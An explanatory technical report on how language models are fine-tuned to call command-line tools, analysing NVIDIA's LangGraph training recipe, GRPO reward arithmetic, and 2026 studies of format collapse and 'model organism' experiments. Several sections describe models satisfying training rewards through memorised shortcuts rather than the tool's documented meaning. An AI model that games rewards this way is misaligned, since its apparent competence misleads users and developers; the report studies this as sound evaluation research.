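# Why a language model fine-tuned on a new command-line tool can look competent without understanding it

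## How a language model calls a tool and how it is trained to do so

A command-line tool is a program that people operate by typing a command name, often a subcommand, and then flags, which are named options such as `--port` that may take a value. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can also operate such a tool if other software runs what it writes. When a tool is rare or new, developers often fine-tune a model on it, which means training the model further on a narrower task. Afterwards the model may issue correct commands nearly every time. This may be because it works from the tool's documentation, or because it has memorised which strings go with which requests.

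Take the request "start a local server on port 8123", put to a model that operates the command-line tool of LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents. The chip maker NVIDIA uses nearly the same request in a tutorial on training a model for this tool, and pairs it with a reference command:

```
langgraph dev --port 8123 --no-browser
```

Someone who had read the documentation could work this out. LangChain's *Local development & testing* describes two subcommands that start a local server: `dev`, a lightweight server for quick iteration, and `up`, a production-like environment. `up` needs Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, and occupies port 8123, as LangChain explains in its troubleshooting advice. `dev` uses port 2024 by default, according to Mintlify's copy of the documentation. So the bare request has two defensible answers, one of which needs no port flag.

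NVIDIA's wording, "local dev server", removes the ambiguity. But it also puts the subcommand's name in the request along with the port number, so a model could copy both into the command without using any description of what `dev` does. The request doesn't mention the `--no-browser` flag, which keeps the tool from opening a browser window, so a model that supplies it every time has most likely learned it from examples. The model could produce the correct command in any of these ways, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence of which one it used.

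### A tool call is text

A language model cannot run anything itself, so it requests a tool by writing a tool call, which is text made of a tool name and arguments. The developer's own code then runs the tool, as described in Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used open-source library. That code is the harness (many papers call it a scaffold), the software around the model that presents tools, parses and runs the model's calls, and returns the results.

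The harness starts from a schema for each tool, a machine-readable statement of the tool's name, its parameters and their permitted values. NVIDIA gives an example on its page for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the model that its LangGraph tutorial trains. One schema defines a tool called `calculate_tip`, with two required whole-number parameters, `bill_total` and `tip_percentage`, and another defines `convert_currency`. The harness writes both schemas into the prompt between a pair of markers, followed by the user's question about how much an 18% tip on a $100 bill would be. The model produces some reasoning, then an opening marker, the name `calculate_tip` with the values 100 and 18, and a closing marker. The harness parses the text between the markers and can check the arguments against the schema before it runs the function. It then appends the result to the conversation as text, and the model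 continues from there.

When the arguments fail the check, the model usually gets an error message and tries again, as Ronacher (2026) describes in *Better Models*, a post about a coding harness. Some systems prevent the failure with constrained decoding, which stops the model from producing text that would violate the schema. Without constrained decoding, Ronacher writes, the model is "merely following a learned convention".

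The markers and layout of a tool call, which developers call a tool-call template, differ from one model family to the next. Nemotron's template puts all of a turn's calls into one list inside a single pair of markers, whereas the template in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, gives each call its own pair. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* complains that some providers expect schemas in JSON, a common text format for structured data, while others expect Python function headers. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which mark the user's turns differently, and warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. A model may therefore fail at a tool because the layout is unfamiliar, and it may also choose the wrong command but format it correctly.

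The model receives only a description of the tool. The library in Hugging Face's tool-use guide passes on the function's name, its argument names and types, and its written description, but not its code. In the guide's example, the function for looking up a city's temperature is a stub that returns 22 for every city. The model can't see this, so it tells the user that it is 22°C in Paris. In NVIDIA's tip example, the schemas describe each parameter but not what either function is for. The model correctly chose `calculate_tip`, and the name is clear enough that it would have done so without the parameter descriptions.

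The LangGraph request can also take the form of a structured call. A harness might offer `dev` as a tool with typed parameters, and the model would then write something like this:

```
{"name": "langgraph_dev", "arguments": {"port": 8123, "no_browser": true}}
```

A structured call has the same content as the shell command, but the harness can check it against a schema before anything runs, rejecting a port given as a word or a parameter that does not exist. A shell command typically arrives as a single string, and the harness finds a wrong flag only when the program rejects it. Most controlled experiments on tool use study structured calls or simulated environments with their own action formats. Applying their results to command-line tools is an inference, though the model's task of turning a request into a name and some values is much the same.

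### Training by example and training by reward

Developers teach a model a tool mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they collect requests paired with correct outputs, and the training adjusts the model until it reproduces those outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own outputs, a scorer grades them, and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, sets both inside one formula. Up to averaging, each token of an output contributes this much to the update:

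```
weight × ∇ log π(token | request, earlier tokens)
```

Here π is the probability that the model gives the token, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise that probability. In SFT the outputs come from a dataset and every weight is 1. SFT therefore treats every example in the dataset as correct, so if each example command ends in `--no-browser`, the model learns to end its commands that way. In RL the outputs are sampled from the model, and the weight depends on the score. A negative weight makes the tokens less likely.

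The score can come from people, another model, or a program. A score computed by a program is called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reasoning model with the equally weighted sum of two such rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. For commands, the program can check that the output parses and compare it with a reference. NVIDIA stresses that the same output then always gets the same reward, which human judges could not guarantee. But this consistency doesn't ensure that the comparison is a good test. Under a strict match with the reference above, `langgraph dev --port 8123` would get no reward because it lacks a flag that the user never mentioned.

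Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, has become the usual RL method for rewards of this kind. The training program draws a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores each, and weights each output by how far its score lies above or below the group's average. This weight is the advantage. For output i with reward r_i, in a group whose rewards are r:

```
A_i = (r_i - mean(r)) / std(r)
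```

In an example from NVIDIA's tutorial, the model writes ten commands for one request. One is valid and earns 1, and the other nine are invalid and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.1, and the variance is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The valid command's advantage is therefore 0.9 / 0.3 = +3, and each invalid command's is −0.1 / 0.3, or about −0.33. (Dividing by ten follows the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Software that divides by nine gets about +2.85 and −0.32.) The one success thus has nine times as much weight in training as any single failure, in the opposite direction. If nine commands were valid and one invalid, each valid command's advantage would be about +0.33 and the invalid command's would be −3.

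Because of the normalisation, an output's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group, not on the size of the reward. *DAPO* (2025) describes a large open-source RL system that scores right answers +1 and wrong ones −1. The ten samples would get the same advantages on that scale.

In this basic form of GRPO, every token of an output receives the same advantage. The successful command's +3 applies to `dev`, `8123` and `--no-browser`, and to any reasoning the model wrote beforehand, whether or not it was sound. The update therefore makes the whole output more likely. Over many prompts, the effects on accidental parts tend to cancel out because those parts also appear in failures, but the effect on a part that accompanies every success does not cancel.

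If all ten commands earn the same reward, every r_i equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With minor exceptions, the model learns nothing from that prompt, whether all ten commands were right or all ten were wrong. GRPO as first published also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and that penalty can still change the parameters, but *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations omit it. *Taming the Thinker* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to recompute the advantages token by token, so that groups with equal rewards still contribute to training.

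This matters for an unfamiliar tool. Suppose a model gets a certain command right once in a hundred attempts. With ten samples, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the model learns nothing from most visits to that prompt. With the 64 samples per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the chance is still about 53%. *DAPO* discards groups whose samples all get the same reward and draws fresh prompts until the batch is full, which saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this filter biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. A rare success also helps more slowly than its large advantage suggests, because GRPO clips each update. Clipping most restricts improbable tokens, such as those in an unusual flag name early in training. *DAPO* calculates that under the usual setting a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit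 applies, while a token already at 0.9 is effectively free to rise.

Developers avoid the cold start by combining SFT and RL. DeepSeek-AI trained one model by RL alone, then built its main model in alternating stages of SFT and RL. Nemotron had also been trained in several stages before NVIDIA chose it for the LangGraph tutorial. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the technical report on the model family, lists SFT aimed at tool use, a round of GRPO, and further tool-use stages with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. When such a model does well on a new tool, some of the skill may predate the fine-tuning, so a fair test has to score the model both before and after fine-tuning.

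Late in training, a prompt stops changing the model once every command sampled for it earns full reward, regardless of how the model arrives at those commands.

### What it would mean to understand the tool

Even perfect test scores would be limited evidence that a model understands a tool, because the test usually resembles the training. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations of RL-trained agents use the environment in which the agents were trained, often with closely overlapping tasks. A model that has memorised which commands go with which requests does well under those conditions.

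This report defines understanding by a model's behaviour, without reference to inner experience, so that experiments can test for it. A model understands a tool to the extent that its commands change correctly when the tool's documented behaviour changes. It matches patterns to the extent that its commands follow familiar words regardless of the documentation.

Suppose a tester edits both LangGraph's tool and the documentation in the prompt so that `up` starts the lightweight server, `dev` starts the one in Docker, and `--listen` sets the port. If a user asks for a lightweight local server on port 8123, the correct command is now `langgraph up --listen 8123`. A model that writes `langgraph dev --port 8123` is following the old interface. Responding correctly also means keeping the command the same when an edit doesn't affect it. If the tester changes only the default of an unrelated flag,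 a model that alters its command is not tracking the documentation either.

Tools do change in this way. An older reference page, LangChain's *LangGraph CLI*, lists a `test` subcommand that exposes port 8123 by default, while the company's later guide to local development describes `dev` and `up`. Memorised commands work well, and may even be quicker to produce, until a new version changes the tool.

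The definition applies only if the new documentation is available to the model, normally in its prompt. If a model fails on a renamed flag that it had no way to learn about, the failure shows only that its knowledge is out of date.

Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree, and one model can show both habits, even in a single command. Given the edited tool, a model might write `langgraph dev --listen 8123`, taking the flag from the new documentation and the subcommand from its training. It might also consult the documentation closely for a subcommand it has seldom used, but ignore the documentation for `dev`, which it wrote thousands of times in training.

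## How a training reward can be satisfied without understanding the tool

The LangGraph example comes from NVIDIA's *How to Train an AI Agent for Command-Line Tasks with Synthetic Data*, which gives a complete training recipe with simplified code, so a reader can work out what each stage tests. The post provides no evidence that the recipe works, because NVIDIA reports neither the model's accuracy before and after training nor any results on requests kept out of training.

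### What the LangGraph recipe checks

Few people have published logs of their work with LangGraph's command line, so NVIDIA generates the training data. A sampler picks one of five subcommands (`new`, `dev`, `up`, `build` and `dockerfile`), a port number from 3000 to 8999, and one of three project templates. A language model then gets the prompt "Write a request to {command} with {template} on port {port}". The same model converts its request into a structured command, which becomes the reference. A filter removes records that don't match a pattern. NVIDIA then uses GRPO to train the smaller Nemotron model, with a reward that compares the commands it produces with the references.

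The prompt for writing requests attaches a port and a template to every subcommand, even though no subcommand accepts both. In LangChain's documentation, only `new` takes `--template`, and only `dev` and `up` take `--port`. A request to build with the memory-agent template on port 4512 therefore has no correct command. The model that writes the reference has to drop part of the request or invent a flag, and the printed prompt for this step includes no documentation. NVIDIA's examples are cleaner, so the real pipeline may differ from the simplified code.

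The filter is a regular expression, a pattern that the text of a command must match. NVIDIA suggests this one:

```
^langgraph\s+(dev|build|up|dockerfile)\b
```

It requires the word `langgraph`, some space, and one of four subcommands. NVIDIA writes that with this check "the syntax is always valid", but the pattern ignores everything after the subcommand. All of these commands pass:

```
langgraph dev --port banana
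langgraph dev --prot 8123
langgraph build --port 4512
```

The first command gives a word where the tool expects a whole number, and the second misspells the flag. The third uses a flag that `build` doesn't have and leaves out the image tag, which LangChain lists as required. The pattern also rejects every correct `langgraph new` command, although the sampler draws `new` a fifth of the time. If NVIDIA used the pattern as printed, the model never trained on an example of `new`. It also wouldn't have seen `deploy` or `validate`, which appear in LangChain's package index but not in the sampler or the filter.

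The reward in the post's code has three cases:

```
-1               if the output is not valid JSON
-1               if the command name differs from the reference
flag accuracy    otherwise
```

NVIDIA doesn't define "flag accuracy". It presumably means the share of the reference's flags that the model reproduces with the right values. Whatever the exact definition, the code compares the model's command with the reference as text and never runs it. The published code doesn't use LangGraph at any stage, from writing the requests to scoring the answers. If a reference contains a mistake, nothing catches it, and a model that writes the correct command loses reward.

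The post's text describes a looser reward than the code does, giving +1 for a valid command, −1 for an invalid one and 0 for an ambiguous one. It counts a command as valid if it starts with `langgraph`, uses only approved subcommands and flags, and comes without commentary. A model could therefore earn +1 each time by answering every request with `langgraph dev`. The code prevents this by comparing the command with a reference, so the argument below assumes the code's version.

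After training, NVIDIA adds a validator that checks each command against a list of permitted ones, and the user must approve the command before it runs. These steps guard against dangerous commands more than wrong ones, because a user who doesn't know LangGraph can't tell whether `up` or `dev` is the right choice. In the post's sample conversation, the user asks for the server to come online, approves `langgraph up --wait`, and is told that the server has started on port 8000. LangChain gives 8123 as the port for `up`, so the conversation is probably an illustration rather than a log of a real run.

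### Two policies with equal reward

A shortcut policy is a way of choosing commands that earns full reward in training without using the tool's documented meaning. For requests like NVIDIA's, three rules are enough:

1. If the request contains "dev", "up", "build" or "Dockerfile", use the subcommand of that name.
2. If it contains a four-digit number, add `--port` and the number.
3. If it contains the word "tag", add `--tag` and whatever follows.

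A policy that reads the documentation takes longer. It compares the user's request with the description of each subcommand, picks the subcommand that fits, and then searches its options for flags that set the requested values.

Suppose the prompt contains the documentation and the training data include the three requests below. These invented requests follow the recipe's style, and each reference contains only what the user asked for.

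| Request | Shortcut policy | Documentation-reading policy | Command from both | Reward to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the dev server on port 4100. | "dev" gives `dev`; 4100 goes after `--port` | `dev` runs the server in development mode; `--port` sets its port | `langgraph dev --port 4100` | 1 |
| Bring the server up in Docker on port 5250. | "up" gives `up`; 5250 goes after `--port` | `up` runs the server in Docker; `--port` sets its port | `langgraph up --port 5250` | 1 |
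| Build an image with the tag shop:v2. | "build" gives `build`; shop:v2 goes after `--tag` | `build` makes a Docker image; `--tag` names it | `langgraph build --tag shop:v2` | 1 |

The rewards are equal because the commands are identical. Write π(x) for the command that a policy gives for request x, ref(x) for the reference, and r for the reward. The average reward of a policy is then

```
J(π) = average over requests x of r(π(x), ref(x))
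```

If the two policies give the same command for every request the generator produces, J is the same for both, whatever function r is. A stricter comparison of flags wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would more requests of a similar kind.

GRPO doesn't favour reading over a shortcut when both produce the right command. If a model reaches that command by the shortcut in five of ten attempts and by reading in the other five, all ten earn the same reward and the update favours neither route. If other attempts in the group fail, the successful ones all get the same positive advantage, whichever route they took.

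A test set from the same generator has the same blind spot. The sampler can draw 5 × 6,000 × 3 = 90,000 combinations of subcommand, port and template, whereas NVIDIA describes hundreds of training records, so nearly every test request would contain a combination the model had never seen. A high score would therefore look like generalisation, even though the model only has to copy the new port number from the request.

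The two policies give different answers to a request such as "Start the dev server so that I can attach a remote debugger on port 5678". LangChain's documentation lists a separate `--debug-port` flag for this, so the documentation-reading policy outputs `--debug-port 5678`. The shortcut policy outputs `--port 5678`, which moves the server to that port without enabling debugging. NVIDIA's sampler has only one kind of port, so its data would rarely, if ever, include such a request. Even if 1% of generated requests distinguished the policies, the shortcut would still get the other 99% right, and a random test of 100 requests would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none that distinguished them. To see the difference reliably, a tester has to write such requests on purpose or change the tool's interface.

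Unlike the references so far, both reference commands in NVIDIA's own table of examples contain more than the user asked for, so the reward favours memory. The `dev` command includes `--no-browser`, which the user didn't request. The command for "Build the project image for both amd64 and arm64" includes the tag `my-graph:multi`. A careful reader could learn from the documentation that `build` needs a tag, but not that it should be this one.

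If flag accuracy is the share of reference flags reproduced with the right values, a policy that relies on the request and the documentation matches one flag of two and gets 0.5 on each of these examples, while a policy that has memorised them gets 1. In a group of ten attempts, five of each kind, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the memorised commands get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. GRPO then pushes the model towards the unrequested flag. An extra `--no-browser` is probably harmless to the user, but a model trained this way has learned to follow the examples where the documentation gives no reason to.

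We can't tell from this which policy a model actually learns. Nemotron had extensive tool training before NVIDIA's recipe, and it may already consult documentation when the prompt contains some. GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces in its own attempts, so a model that starts out reading the documentation might keep doing so. A model trained without documentation in its prompt has nothing to read, so it is more likely to learn some kind of memorised rule. A model could also learn a mixture of the two. Because the policies earn equal reward, neither the training score nor a test from the same generator can distinguish them, and finding out which one a model has learned takes an experiment.

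### Running the command

An apparent remedy is to run each command and score the result. NVIDIA's training framework, NeMo Gym, includes an environment that does this, a simulated office with tools for email and similar tasks. In one example, a user asks for an email about a team meeting, and the correct call adds that email to a database. According to NVIDIA's implementation notes, the verifier replays the model's calls in a fresh environment alongside the reference calls, then compares the final database states. It doesn't require a particular sequence of calls, so a model that takes an unusual route, or makes a mistake and repairs it, can still earn full reward.

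The same approach would fix several faults in the LangGraph recipe. `-t` and `--tag` would count as equal because they do the same thing. A command that omitted `--no-browser` would still get credit for starting a server on the right port. A reference command such as `langgraph build --port 4512` would fail on its first run, showing the developer that the data were wrong.

But running the commands does not distinguish the two policies on the requests in the table, because identical commands have identical effects. The shortcut therefore earns full reward on those requests under either kind of check. An execution-based reward also measures only the effects that the developer thought to check. If the check only tests whether a server responds on port 4100, `langgraph up --port 4100` passes even when the user wanted the lightweight development server. To catch that error, the check has to test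 which kind of server is running.

Scoring LangGraph commands by their effects also requires a lot of setup. A developer would need a working project, Docker for `up` and `build`, a free port for each parallel attempt, and a way to clean up afterwards. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, a paper on agents that call tools over a long dialogue, says that fully deterministic simulated environments take a lot of work to build and revise. It proposes having a language model infer the final state from the record of the interaction instead. This takes less work, but the reward then depends on what the second model infers each tool call does.

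Two small, informal projects, neither of them a controlled study, show how execution-based rewards behave in practice. *Multi-Turn RL for Code Debugging* (2026) describes a personal project in which the developer invented a small language for querying tables and trained Qwen2.5-7B to repair faulty programs written in it. The model could run code, inspect tables, read the language's documentation and submit an answer. A submission earned a reward of 1 if it returned the same rows as the correct program, and 0 otherwise.

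On 481 test problems with a single error, accuracy rose from 50.5% with the best prompt to 86.1% after SFT and RL. The test databases had layouts that were absent from training, so the model can't have memorised the answers by column name. But the language was the same, so a model that had memorised its syntax and the usual kinds of error would also do well. On 177 problems where the program computed something the programmer didn't intend, such as a sum instead of an average, accuracy rose from 0.6% to only 28.2%.

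The developer also noticed that the model tended to inspect the tables first after SFT alone. After RL it often skipped this step, because the reward counted only correct submissions. In one example the trained model inspected nothing and ran one altered program after another, until an error message on the fifth turn pointed it to the right column. Each problem came with its expected output, so the model could compare its results with it before submitting. Such trial and error is a reasonable way to debug, and it responds to how the tool really behaves, but the model can earn full reward this way without reading the documentation.

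The other project shows why developers fall back on comparing text. In *AwkAI*, a Stanford student's course report, Mishra (2025) trained a model of only 0.5 billion parameters to write commands for Awk, a command-line tool for processing text. The dataset had 578 examples. The first reward gave 1 if the command ran and produced exactly the right output, 0.2 if it ran with the wrong output, and 0 otherwise. A command that prints its input unchanged would therefore get at least 0.2 on almost any request, though Mishra reports no sign that the model found this shortcut.

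Few commands ran at all, and several that were nearly right but had a misplaced quotation mark earned as little as nonsense. Mishra then switched to a reward that gave partial credit of 0.1 to 0.9 for string similarity to the expected result and penalized commands that failed to compile. The average reward still didn't visibly rise over the training run plotted in the report. Because the model was so small and had so little data, this is weak evidence about execution-based rewards in general. But it does show the problem that text similarity is meant to solve. Most commands from a model new to a tool fail, and an all-or-nothing check doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures.

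### Scoring text against checked references

A developer can also keep the text comparison and improve the references. Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) did this in *KaliBench* for Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools. They had a language model write requests and commands from each tool's official documentation. When they first inspected the commands by hand, they found that more than half contained invented or misspelled options, even though the model had been given the documentation. NVIDIA's filter would have caught almost none of these errors, because it checks nothing after the subcommand.

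Li and colleagues had a second model review the data, ran every surviving command in a sandbox, and had people inspect suspicious cases. After these checks and the removal of near-duplicates, 8,504 of the 27,700 pairs remained. The sandbox run mainly showed whether the tool and its options existed. Many commands named made-up files or addresses, so the researchers accepted commands that failed for other reasons. Some reference commands with the wrong meaning therefore reached the human stage. One request was to run Git with a certain working directory, which calls for `-C`, but the reference used an option that changes something else. A model that followed Git's documentation correctly would have lost reward on that example.

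With references checked in advance, the reward needs no execution. A parser splits the model's command into parts and computes three scores. The first is 1 if the tool's name is right and 0 otherwise. The second measures agreement on flags, with aliases such as `-h` and `--help` treated as equal, and the third measures agreement on the remaining arguments. Both use F1, which combines the share of the model's items that are right (precision) with the share of the reference's items that the model found (recall):

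```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The Total Score is the average of the three scores. The training reward is based on these scores, plus a bonus for an exact match.

This scoring is more lenient than NVIDIA's for `langgraph dev --port 8123 --no-browser`. A model that leaves out `--no-browser` has a flag precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 and its Total Score is (1 + 0.67 + 1) / 3, or about 0.89. This partial credit gives a model something to learn from before it can write whole commands, but it can also give substantial credit to serious errors. If the model writes `up` instead of `dev` and keeps both flags, it still gets 0.67 because only the remaining argument is wrong. The flag score, as the paper defines it, compares the names of flags and not their values, so a command with port 9999 instead of 8123 would keep a Total Score of 1 and lose only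 the exact-match bonus.

The benchmark's split is more informative than a random sample of NVIDIA's requests would be. The training set covers 962 tools and the test set covers all 1,642, so 680 tools were held out of the fine-tuning data entirely. An improvement confined to the 962 trained tools would suggest that the model had memorised commands, while an improvement on the other 680 would need a different explanation. Li and colleagues give no separate score for the held-out tools, and their published averages combine both groups.

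The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter cybersecurity model and tested it with the request alone and with the request plus documentation for 20 candidate tools, including the right one. A third of the training prompts also included documentation. The table gives the percentage of commands that matched the reference exactly.

| Fine-tuning | Request alone | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
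| None | 19.7 | 67.2 |
| GRPO | 28.1 | 66.7 |
| SFT | 30.6 | 77.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 32.2 | 69.4 |

GRPO added more than eight points when the model had to work from the request alone, and nothing when it had documentation. With documentation, GRPO corrected 537 commands that the original model had got wrong, but broke 562 that it had got right. There was room to improve, since SFT on the same data gained almost ten points with documentation. Running GRPO after SFT erased most of that gain.

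This is roughly what one would expect if GRPO had mainly strengthened the model's memory of commands. Li and colleagues suggest that the GRPO-trained versions may use full documentation less effectively. But the evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from one base model, and the training method was not the only difference, because the GRPO versions also wrote out reasoning before each command and the SFT version did not. The GRPO-trained model also still benefited from documentation. It got 33.0% of commands exactly right when given only the names of the 20 candidate tools, and adding their documentation doubled that.

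## What reinforcement learning changes in the model: skills, formats and control tokens

After GRPO, Li and colleagues' model failed on some commands it had previously got right. It may have lost the ability to write those commands, or it may have kept that ability but now respond to the same prompts with something else. A single test score can't distinguish between these cases, but several experiments from 2026 can, at least for small models, though none used a command-line tool.

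### Training as selection among behaviours

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a fine-tuned model as a mixture of policies. For a prompt x, the probability that the model gives output y is

```
π(y | x) = w_1 π_1(y | x) + w_2 π_2(y | x) + ...
```

Each π_i is a complete way of behaving, which may depend on cues in the prompt, and the weight w_i is the share of attempts in which the model behaves that way. The researchers suppose that RL leaves the policies alone and changes only the weights. Behind each weight is an adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit means a larger weight. If policy i earns an average reward r_i on the training prompts, and the whole mixture earns R, then RL moves the logit of policy i at the rate

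```
w_i × (r_i - R)
```

Any policy that gets less reward than the best one becomes rarer, and its frequency approaches zero. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two policies tie for best, the one that starts out more common keeps growing more common relative to the other.

RL could entrench a shortcut that earns no more reward than reading the documentation, just because the model used the shortcut more often at the start. Suppose a model uses the shortcut in 50% of its attempts, reads the documentation in 30% and fails in 20%, and that both successful routes earn a reward of 1 while failures earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the shortcut's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the logit for reading rises at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. By the time failures are down to 1% of attempts, the shortcut accounts for about 78% and reading for about 21%. Every correct command gets the same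 credit, but the model samples the shortcut more often and so reinforces it more often. The calculation assumes fixed policies and plain gradient ascent, whereas GRPO rescales and clips its updates.

The researchers tested the idea on a real model, Google's small Gemma 3 1B Instruct, using multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each question and wrote example answers for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, so a reader can see which policy the model is using. After SFT on 1,500 of these examples, the model answered as each character about half the time.

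The researchers then ran RL on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% that Gemma had scored before any of this training. Under label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model was refusing questions under B that it could answer under A. RL on label B instead made Bob dominant and reduced accuracy under label A to zero.

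The result held in several variations. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 27B, accuracy under the untrained label fell to zero in every run. The same happened when the researchers dropped the labels and used two different benchmarks as the cue. In another version, Alice reasoned in English and Bob in Chinese, and neither gave a name. After RL for Bob, the model occasionally went back to English under Alice's label and, in rare cases, answered correctly.

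In one variation, the labels were years, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. RL on questions marked 2025 improved accuracy for 2025, and further RL on 2026 improved it for 2026, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero throughout. If a model treated a tool's version numbers this way, a developer could retrain it on each release and see the score recover every time, but it would still fail on the next release.

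However, the researchers had trained these models to refuse questions, and ordinary examples of tool use contain no pattern that clear-cut. Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction "deliberately simple" and say that it may not closely resemble natural failures. They also found it hard to remove all the artificial features at once. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an earlier version of the work (ICLR 2026), describes the labels as formatting tags and includes the same caution. (A model organism is a model that researchers build with a known flaw in order to study it.) The experiment therefore shows that RL on one format can wipe out performance on another while the underlying skill survives, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

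### How tool calls fall apart

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, report a training failure that they did not deliberately induce. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of tool calls over several turns of conversation. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it produced both the right final state and the right path of calls, and 0 otherwise. When the researchers applied GRPO directly to the Qwen2.5 model, its reward suddenly dropped partway through training. Its score on the test tasks fell from 3.5% before training to zero afterward.

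The markers that open and close a tool call, and the one that ends the turn, are control tokens, which carry no content of their own. As RL went on, the outputs deteriorated in stages. First, fragments of call syntax began to appear in ordinary replies. In one example, the model writes "The result is" and then an opening marker, an end-of-turn marker and a closing marker, with no call among them. By the end, most outputs were just an opening marker followed immediately by the end-of-turn marker, with no tool named for the harness to run.

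Hao and colleagues conclude that RL raised the probability of certain control tokens so far that the model combined them wrongly. This fits how GRPO assigns credit. The control tokens appear in every successful call, so each success makes them more likely, whatever else the call contains. GRPO can hardly repair a complete collapse, because it provides almost no training signal when every attempt gets a reward of 0. But the researchers' evidence for the cause is mainly how the frequency of each kind of output changed during training. They didn't hold the control tokens fixed to see whether the collapse would still occur.

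To find out whether the Qwen2.5 model still had the skill, the researchers tested it on a second benchmark, ACEBench, which has unfamiliar tools. They ran the benchmark once in Qwen's own template, which the model had used in training, and once in ACEBench's template, which was new to it. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Training | BFCL-V3, familiar template | ACEBench, familiar template | ACEBench, new template |
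|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| SFT | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | 24.75 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0 |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, with written critiques | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The GRPO row is the best evidence that the collapse was a matter of format. The model scored zero on ACEBench in the familiar template but came within about a point of the untrained model in the new one. It could evidently still choose a tool and fill in the arguments when the prompt didn't trigger the broken pattern. But it already had this skill before RL, and there is no sign in the scores that RL improved it. Every version of the model also scored zero on ACEBench's multi-turn tasks in the new template, so the remaining skill covers only simpler tasks.

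The model trained by SFT alone had the opposite failure. It could handle ACEBench's tools in the familiar template, where it scored 24.1, but it scored zero in the new template.

In both cases the template determines whether the model shows a skill, much as the labels did for Alice and Bob. But the mixture account can't explain why the GRPO model collapsed, because in that account RL favours whatever earns the most reward, and an empty tool call earns none.

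### What interleaving SFT with RL costs

Hao and colleagues stabilised training by alternating rounds of RL with rounds of SFT (last two rows of the table). For the SFT rounds, they collected the tasks on which every sampled attempt had failed. In the first version they trained the model on the correct calls for those tasks, and in the second they added critiques that GPT-5 mini wrote of the model's attempts. Both versions avoided the collapse and had the best scores on BFCL-V3. They also worked for the Qwen3 model, which scored 23.25 with the first version and 19.5 with the second, compared with 12.5 with no training and 1.5 with GRPO alone.

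But the interleaved Qwen2.5 models did worse than the untrained one whenever the template or the tools were unfamiliar. In the new template, their scores were less than half the untrained model's. Even in the familiar template, they scored 21.6 and 25.8 on ACEBench's tools, compared with 31.6 for the untrained model. A developer who looked only at BFCL-V3 would see a large improvement. The equivalent for a command-line tool would be a model that gets better at the commands in its training set but worse at using a different tool or harness.

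Running SFT once before RL was less reliable. It prevented the collapse in the Qwen2.5 model, but the Qwen3 model's performance improved for a while and then fell to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 failure to a template mismatch. Qwen3 can reason before it answers, and when a developer turns this off, the template requires an empty reasoning block. The RL prompts included this block, but the SFT examples did not. If they are right, leaving a few tokens out of the SFT examples was enough to undo the training.

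### An old format that survives retraining

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaVT*, found that a model can revert to a tool-call format that its fine-tuning never used. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to call a tool that crops out a segment of a video for closer inspection. Their SFT examples used the model's native tool-call tag. The model's outputs were well formed under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. RL needs varied attempts, so it also samples less probable tokens. Under sampling, the model often switched to a tool-code tag and wrote Python instead of JSON. It also left blocks unclosed. Within nine steps of ordinary GRPO, the share of responses that closed their reasoning block fell from 52% to 27%.

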